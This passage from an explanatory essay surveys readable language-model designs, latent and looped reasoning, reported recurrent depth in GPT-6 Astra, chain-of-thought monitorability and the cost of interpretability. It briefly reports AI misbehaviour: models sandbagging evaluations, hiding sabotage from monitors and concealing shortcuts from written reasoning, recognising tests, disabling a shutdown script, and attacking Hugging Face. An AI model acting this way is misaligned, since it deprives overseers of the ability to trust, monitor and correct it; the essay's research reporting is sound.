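Steerling-8B scores higher overall than the two weakest comparison models only because of its mathematics scores, and it has the lowest average on the other five tests. Much of its mathematics performance comes from a final training stage with extra mathematical text, which raised its accuracy on school word problems from 14% to 44%. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, 26% below the average of five similarly trained models. The comparison models all date from 2023 to early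 2025, and current models are far more capable.

The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can work at this size and perform roughly like an early open model. It can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the other models had more compute and different training text, and all but LLaDA write from left to right. Steerling's training also had a problem unrelated to concepts. For much of pretraining, the schedule blanked out more than half of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The final stage raised the score to 46%, still well below LLaMA3's 65%.

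To isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, someone would have to train an ordinary diffusion model of the same size on the same text with the same schedule. Steerling's pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so training the second model would have roughly doubled the compute. Without that comparison, the concept layer could account for most of the six-point gap or none of it.

### How much of a prediction has a name

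Madsen and colleagues measure how much the model relies on concepts by taking the absolute values of the three contributions to each logit and calculating the share that comes from known and unknown concepts together. In the "oven" example, this share would be 2.9 out of 3.5, or 83%. It averaged 85% after pretraining, 88% after the final training stage and 89% after instruction training, with the residual making up the rest.

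These figures overstate how much of a prediction someone could read. They combine named and unnamed concepts, and the report doesn't give the named share separately. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones, so up to four-fifths of the active concepts have no label from Atlas. Someone has to work out what those mean after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The figures also ignore signs, which hides cancellation between contributions. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

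In the finished model, the known and unknown concepts have sparse but graded activations, and the residual is an ordinary continuous vector, so none of these activations is discrete. The model comes closest to using discrete states during training, when it often receives the true yes-or-no labels in place of its own scores. In a small experiment, phasing these labels out completely during pretraining did not measurably change capability, but it made the concepts much less faithful to their names. An AI judge rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept makes more likely, and the average rating was about 2.6 out of 5 when the labels were phased out and 3.7 when they were kept.

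The full model scored 3.77 on the same test. In the small models, this score and the concepts' share of the logits both rose with compute, which is evidence against the concern that larger models would learn to avoid the concept layer. But the trend was noisy, and Steerling's share was 88%, below the 92% the trend predicted.

The design has 134,928 concept vectors in only 4,096 dimensions, so some of them must overlap. Madsen and colleagues also argue that the design avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector, but that doesn't follow when the vectors overlap.

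An even larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, which are as dense as in any other model. If Steerling-8B is adding two numbers, the concept layer might show that a concept such as arithmetic favoured a digit, but not how the earlier layers computed the answer. Madsen and colleagues accept this and claim only that certain questions about an output have reliable answers. Their labels also suit topics better than reasoning, since each applies to a whole passage of about 150 tokens or more.

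Steering tests whether people can predict what changing a concept does. The researchers added a concept's vector to the activations in the transformer layers and had an AI judge score the resulting text from 0 to 2. After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Some rarer concepts could not be activated at any strength the researchers tried. The final training stage, which included training the model to respond to steering, raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. In shorter runs with and without this steering training, scores on ordinary tests hardly differed. The named concept layer alone therefore didn't make the model easy to control, but a little extra training helped without a clear loss of capability.

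### Prototypes in place of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (2026) tries to make a different part of the model readable by replacing attention with a set of learned vectors called prototypes. These act as shared channels that gather information from the text and pass it on, some over short stretches and others over long ones. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares every token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With prototypes, the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, so on long texts this readable design could need less computation than an ordinary transformer.

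Although nobody labels the prototypes, some come to stand for ideas that people can name, such as "woman", and changing a prototype can alter the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The paper reports that the model scales well with size and data compared with its baselines, and does well at generating text and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

The prototypes carry information between tokens in the middle of the computation, which Steerling's concept layer can't demonstrate. A few prototypes have clear names, but that doesn't establish how many of the others do. GLUE mostly tests choosing a label for a sentence or a pair of sentences, so a good score is weak evidence that a design could compete with large general-purpose models.

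## Reasoning in written words or in vectors, 2022 to 2026

Leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of their computation already passes through a discrete state that people can read. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a 540-billion-parameter model a few worked examples to imitate, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 18% to 57%. That gain was measured against answering straight away. A model that reasoned at the same length in vectors, without turning them into words, might do better still, and several groups have tried to build one.

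### How narrow the bottleneck is

At each step of written reasoning, the model commits to a single token. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, that token can carry at most 17 bits. The vector behind it takes up tens of thousands of bits in storage. Even Cho and colleagues' binary features carried about 700 bits, roughly 40 times a token's maximum. Most tokens carry much less than 17 bits. If the preceding text makes a token 90% likely, it adds only 0.15 bits.

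The bottleneck is only partial, however, because attention heads processing a new token can still read the continuous states the model computed for earlier tokens. Each head can read only states from layers below its own. A head in layer 10 can use what the first nine layers computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 40 computed. A result from the top layers can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a token.

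This limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. A model with 100 layers can run at most 100 of them in a row before it has to write a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain is about 100,000 layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls the amount of thinking a model can do in one step its depth, and explains that even the best current models can't solve a complex problem in a single step. Someone reading the tokens sees everything that returns to the first layer, but nothing that attention carries across from earlier states.

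### Coconut

The best-known attempt to remove the bottleneck is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024). An ordinary model chooses a token and takes that token's vector as its next input. In latent mode, Coconut uses the model's final vector directly instead. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words.

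Nobody has examples of good reasoning in vectors, so Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and replace the steps with vectors one at a time. For a solution with three steps, the model first learns to write all three and the answer. Vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two and the answer. The second step is replaced next, and then the third. The loss counts only the words that come after the vectors, so the vectors are trained to help the model predict those words, not to summarise the steps they replaced.

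They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In ProntoQA and ProsQA, the model solves logic puzzles about made-up categories, for example by working out whether every member of one group belongs to another. ProsQA requires more search because it has more dead ends.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
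| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's staged training, but no vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Reasoning in words worked better on arithmetic, and reasoning in vectors worked much better on ProsQA. The usual explanation is that a written step commits the model to one path, while a vector can keep several open. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the trade-off similarly: choosing a token makes precise computation possible but risks an early mistake. Tokens help with precision because a written 7 is still exactly 7 at the next step, whereas small errors in a vector can build up.

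The fourth row casts doubt on the explanation for ProsQA. A model that went through the same training stages without reasoning vectors scored 95.5%, so nearly all of the 20-point advantage over written steps came from the training schedule. GPT-2 can evidently solve these puzzles within its 12 layers once it has learned to do without written steps. GSM8K is a better test of the vectors, because there they added 12.5 points to what the schedule achieved alone. Coconut still scored 8.8 points below written reasoning on GSM8K, but it generated only about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of computation.

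### Looped transformers at equal compute

More recent work has mostly kept the tokens and added continuous computation before each one. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. It stores about half as many layer weights as a model with 44 separate layers, but it needs about as much computation per token and no less memory for attention to earlier tokens.

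Comparisons at equal parameter counts therefore favor looped models. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the Ouro models from ByteDance are two to three times as parameter-efficient as ordinary ones. But one of them runs its 48 layers four times, so it uses roughly four times the computation of a single pass to match an ordinary model two to three times its size. It would probably need more computation to run than the ordinary model. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which scales looping to a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, argues for comparing models at the same pretraining compute instead.

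*SMELT* (2026) probably has the best controls of the comparisons that do this. According to Raschka, the researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice and narrowed the vectors to offset the second pass's compute. They then added experts to restore the parameter count and adjusted attention to keep its memory use comparable. Their fitted curves imply that, in models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reaches the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute than an ordinary model needs.

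Smaller experiments report larger gains, but their baselines are weaker:

- *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a model that loops two of its layers with a deeper, 21-layer model that takes about as much computation per training step. The looped model scored 2.7 points higher on GSM8K with eight loops and 3.4 points higher with sixteen. If the looped model has 14 layers, like the baseline of the same size, eight loops amount to 28 layers of computation in use and sixteen to 44. The two models are then equal only in training.
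- In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters beat a 48-layer model by 5.4 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar, at the same compute per prediction. But the training text was limited, and the ordinary models did worse as they got deeper, despite a lower training loss. That looks like overfitting. The looped model beat the shallowest ordinary one by only 0.95 points.

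The benefit of looping also depends on scale and task. Raschka summarises tests of Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that lets each token loop a different number of times. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, the looped one often did better at larger sizes, and several of the performance curves nearly met at the largest training budget. In another 2025 study, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics. *SMELT* calculates its savings from average loss on text, so they may understate the benefit for hard reasoning.

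A looped model can still write out its reasoning, so these gains don't require giving up written reasoning. The Full-bandwidth Transformer, from August 2026, goes further by combining each chosen token with the previous step's final vector, so the token is no longer the only route for information from the top layer back to the bottom. Raschka reports that this shortened a one-billion-parameter model's written solutions to mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but that the solutions were no longer shorter after instruction training. The researchers didn't check whether an ordinary, larger model would also have written shorter solutions.

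### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) treats looping as established. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it, and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.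 Either way, a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth of computation between tokens still has to write down most of a long argument.

Kahn also writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but names no study. *SMELT* reports much smaller gains when compute is matched. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

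Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information, but doesn't mention architecture. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the change to greater intelligence rather than architecture. Raschka makes a similar argument from two earlier OpenAI models, where the smaller wrote 80% more tokens than the larger to reach similar performance. A capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without a version of Astra that differs only in its looping.

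### Why words have held up

A language model can write reasoning of some quality before any special training, because it has learned from many texts in which people work through problems. Those texts contain no useful chains of vectors. In the Coconut experiments, a model trained to reason in vectors without first training on written steps scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model that answered without reasoning.

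Written reasoning is also faster to train on. When the whole solution is known in advance, the model can learn from every token in a single parallel pass. Coconut needs each vector to compute the next, so *n* vectors take *n* + 1 passes, one after another. Hao and colleagues leave this inefficiency to future research. Looped models largely avoid it because they loop over layers and can still process all the tokens of a known text at once, which may be why researchers have scaled them much further.

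Reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a language model into a reasoning model, suits discrete steps particularly well. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers. In its simplest form, the update for one solution is the score-function estimator with a baseline:

$$(R - \bar{R})\sum_t \nabla \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

*R* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *R̄* is the average of *R* over all attempts, and *w*ₜ is the token at step *t*. If one attempt in four is right, its tokens get a weight of 0.75 and the tokens of the other three get −0.25. This makes the model more likely to write text that leads to right answers. No gradient has to pass through the choice of a token, so this training needs neither a straight-through estimator nor a soft version of the choice.

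The estimator is as noisy here as elsewhere, since it credits every token in a successful solution, including the useless ones. It still works because the pretrained model already solves some problems, so the reward only has to favour those attempts. Coconut, by contrast, always produces the same first vectors for a given question, so unless someone adds noise, the model can't try different lines of reasoning and keep the best one.

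### How legible the words are

Reading a model's reasoning has already been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that it was one of the few ways investigators could piece together a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Few other readable states in neural networks have proved useful in practice in this way.

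A token can be easy to read without reliably describing the computation behind it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. Where the answer hardly changed, the written reasoning can't have determined it. A model can also leave things out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, which suggests that for now such evasion works mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

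Training can make these omissions more common. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026), it disclosed an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report as finding that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and that in a comparable run where the penalty excluded the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The vocabulary and the 17-bit limit were the same in both runs, so the loss of legibility came entirely from what the training rewarded.

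## Whether readable designs can compete, 2019 to 2026

Developers have kept written reasoning mainly because it makes their models more capable. Most other readable designs make a model less capable or slower, or require more compute. Their prospects depend on the size of this penalty, known as the interpretability tax. Estimates of the tax range from zero to a thousandfold increase in compute. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates draw on very different kinds of data and assume different definitions of what it means to read a model.

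### Many models that fit equally well

The best-known argument that readable models need not be less accurate is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests.

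One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Computing it takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

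$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS may therefore return a shorter list that is less accurate than a longer one, but here the loss in accuracy was small.

Rudin explains such results by the number of good models. Write *L*(*f*) for the loss of a model *f*, and *f*\* for the best model available. The models within a small tolerance ε of the best form the set

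$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on the same data. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that complicated functions often have simpler ones close to them, and that a simple function close to a good one is nearly as good. Noise also helps, because when outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts then turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

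Rudin also limits the claim in that paper, writing that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she counts as problems with little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) likewise makes its case particularly for tabular data with noisy outcomes.

Next-word prediction doesn't fit her division neatly, because text is partly unpredictable. The amount of data is probably the more important difference. With 1,000 test cases and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so nobody can reliably rank two models that are a point apart. If a language model's loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of its average loss over a million tokens is roughly 0.003. The loss gap of 0.33 in the main codebook model is about a hundred times that.

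A readable language model with the same loss as an ordinary one may still exist, but it could take far more compute to find or run. Weight-sparse transformers can match a dense model's loss with enough compute. In work on transformer programs, training failed to find a solution that people could write by hand.

### What the estimates for language models rest on

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models, but the estimate comes from small models trained on Python code. Their evidence of legibility comes from 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. They also say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture, in which case extra compute alone wouldn't make those models legible.

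Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe the performance loss from a readable design as a "small, fixed" offset. They base this on tests of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, using models of up to eight billion parameters trained mostly on web text. They expect the concept layer to make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but that figure doesn't measure the layer's effect on performance.

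The two conclusions can both be true. Gao and colleagues want to follow a computation through the network one connection at a time, while Guide Labs splits the final scores into parts, some named, and leaves most of the computation in 32 dense layers. Rudin's image example is closer to the Guide Labs design. It adds, at the end of an ordinary network, a layer that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of each class, such as a sparrow's head. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the earlier layers remained just as hard to read.

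Madsen and colleagues use the many-good-models idea for a different purpose. Ordinary training arrives at one of many good models, more or less arbitrarily, and a second run might produce an equally good model that works differently inside. An explanation of the first model might then be wrong for the second. Guide Labs fixes the list of named concepts before training, so every run has the same vocabulary, though the weights still differ.

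A shared vocabulary is less valuable if people can't use it to fix a model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested an ordinary model and Steerling-8B, whose concept activations researchers can replace with their own values. The paper concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general text, so they may not have suited the task.

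### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now picks a practical safety problem, finds a measurable task that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it couldn't tell how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders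 were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

The post gives two examples of simpler methods working. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not improve on this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

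Both examples involve large dense models, and the researchers got useful answers without retraining them. That weakens the case for accepting lower performance in exchange for readability, but the team was comparing ways of reading ordinary models, so its results don't show what a readable design could offer. The team's working rules also favour quick results on large models, while most readable designs have been small and slow to develop. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising, though it allows longer for new architectures, and it demands stronger justification for work on very small models.

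Some readers objected that people can rarely plan important discoveries this way. The post accepts that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but says that even the team disagreed about how many. The field still hasn't settled the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both the pragmatic approach and the goal of complete understanding among six current orientations.

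### From multipliers to months

A compute multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. Effective training compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in how well algorithms use it. If it grows *g* times a year, a readable design with a multiplier of *m* reaches a given capability later than an ordinary one by

$$\frac{\log m}{\log g}\ \text{years}.$$

With *g* = 10, a multiplier of 8 to 14 means a delay of 0.9 to 1.15 years, and one of 100 to 1,000 means two to three years. The value of 10 is an assumption that would hold if, for example, each year developers used four times as much computation and algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient. The table also gives the delay in months for slower and faster growth. The codebook multiplier is a rough estimate based on the assumption that models of different sizes train on the same amount of text.

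| Design | Multiplier | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 10 | Delay if *g* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codebooks on attention heads | about 2.6 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 | 18 to 23 | 11 to 14 | 7 to 9 |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 | 40 to 60 | 24 to 36 | 16 to 24 |

Steerling-8B isn't in the table because nobody has measured its multiplier.

If *m* stays the same as models grow, so does the delay, as long as *g* is steady. Now suppose that the multiplier rises with the compute *C* of the ordinary model as

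$$m = k\,C^{\delta}.$$

Since *C* grows by a factor of *g* each year, log *m* rises by δ log *g* a year, and the delay grows by δ years each year. If two designs have the same floor but their reducible losses fall with exponents of 0.050 and 0.045, δ is 0.050/0.045 − 1, or about 0.11, and the readable design falls about six weeks further behind each year. The measurements for concept models and the ParityTransformer show no such growth, but they come from a few fairly small models.

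Faster progress shortens the delay but does not make the readable model more competitive, because at any moment it still performs like an ordinary model trained with 1/*m* of the compute. The formula also assumes that budgets are equal and that every improvement to ordinary models works equally well in readable ones. Optimisers and chip code developed for dense models may not carry over, which would lengthen the delay.

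A weight-sparse model is also far more expensive to run than its dense rivals, and waiting two or three years wouldn't close that gap. The ParityTransformer should have a much smaller gap, since most of its multiplier comes from extra training text.

### Why a developer might refuse even a small tax

For a company that sells access to general-purpose models, a delay of five months may be too long. Customers can compare two models' answers in an afternoon, but few can check how legible the models are. A company that accepts lower performance for legibility when its competitors don't therefore risks losing customers and gains little that they would notice. It can instead use post-hoc methods, which don't reduce the model's capability.

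Rudin adds that the people who profit from a model often don't suffer from its mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Secrecy can also be profitable, because a company would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. This motive is probably weaker for language models, since nobody could rebuild billions of weights from a description of what they do.

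Readable models are easiest to justify for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, where their main drawback is extra work for analysts. A simpler model may even be more accurate in practice, because it needs fewer entries that could be wrong. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

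A legal duty to explain decisions could also make companies pay for readable models, but only if the law is strict about what counts as an explanation. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2018, Rudin read the rules as requiring an explanation but not a readable model, and found it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. A company might therefore comply by producing a rough explanation after the decision.

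She suggested two stronger rules. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that under such a rule, companies would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions. The ban would have little effect on general-purpose language models, because no readable one is known to match the best ordinary ones. The other rule would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would at least produce the matched comparisons that most large readable models lack.

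Readable designs could also be used only for narrow models and monitoring components, so that the compute multiplier applies to a small part of the system. If a monitor would normally need 0.01% of the main model's compute, a version that needs 100 times as much adds only about 1% to the total. Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to a frontier model for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. But a readable monitor isn't necessarily more reliable, as the DeepMind team's disappointing results with classifiers show.

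### Cheaper ways to get a readable model

Developers might also reduce the performance loss from readable designs. Gao, Meng and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. The table shows the largest tests of four strategies for reducing the loss.

| Strategy | Largest test | Effect on performance | What stays hard to read |
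| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add codebooks to a trained model | 410 million parameters | Like an ordinary model about 2.6 times smaller | MLP blocks and the residual stream |
| Make a trained model's attention sparse | 7 billion parameters | Original pretraining loss kept | The vectors that attention moves |
| Couple a sparse model to a dense one | Four layers | Dense model unchanged | Nearly everything outside two tested channels |
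| Make only one layer near the output readable | 8 billion parameters | No matched comparison | All 32 transformer layers |

The best evidence is for converting a trained model into a readable one. The developer trains the original model only once and can still use the ordinary version. Codebooks worked much better in models that started from trained weights than from random ones. The sparse-attention result is more impressive because the model was much larger and kept its original loss.

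B-cos language models are another kind of conversion. An ordinary unit multiplies its input by its weights, which gives a large output when the two point in similar directions. With weights of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

$$\lVert x \rVert\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos\theta),$$

where *x* is the input and θ is its angle to the weights. For an input of length 1 and *B* = 2, a close match with a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81, while a poor one with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 0.01 instead of 0.1. Fine-tuning a trained model with such units encourages its weights to line up with the evidence it uses, so explanations of which words influenced an answer become more faithful. The internal states remain continuous, however.

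Coupling leaves the dense model's performance untouched, but it still requires training a sparse one. There is some evidence that people can learn about a dense model from a readable one even without a bridge between them. The very long lists that caused errors in the bracket counter in Gao and colleagues' sparse model did the same in dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger models. Their estimate of the multiplier implies that the model at GPT-3's level would be very expensive to train.

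Restricting only a few layers, or leaving a side channel such as Steerling-8B's residual, reduces the performance loss because it leaves more of the computation unrestricted. The survey accepts designs with a side channel as readable by construction, but describes them as giving up some fidelity to gain capability.

Current chips gain little speed from zeros scattered among a model's weights. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, which lets a chip skip whole blocks of weights. They haven't yet shown that such a model would be both faster and just as easy to read.
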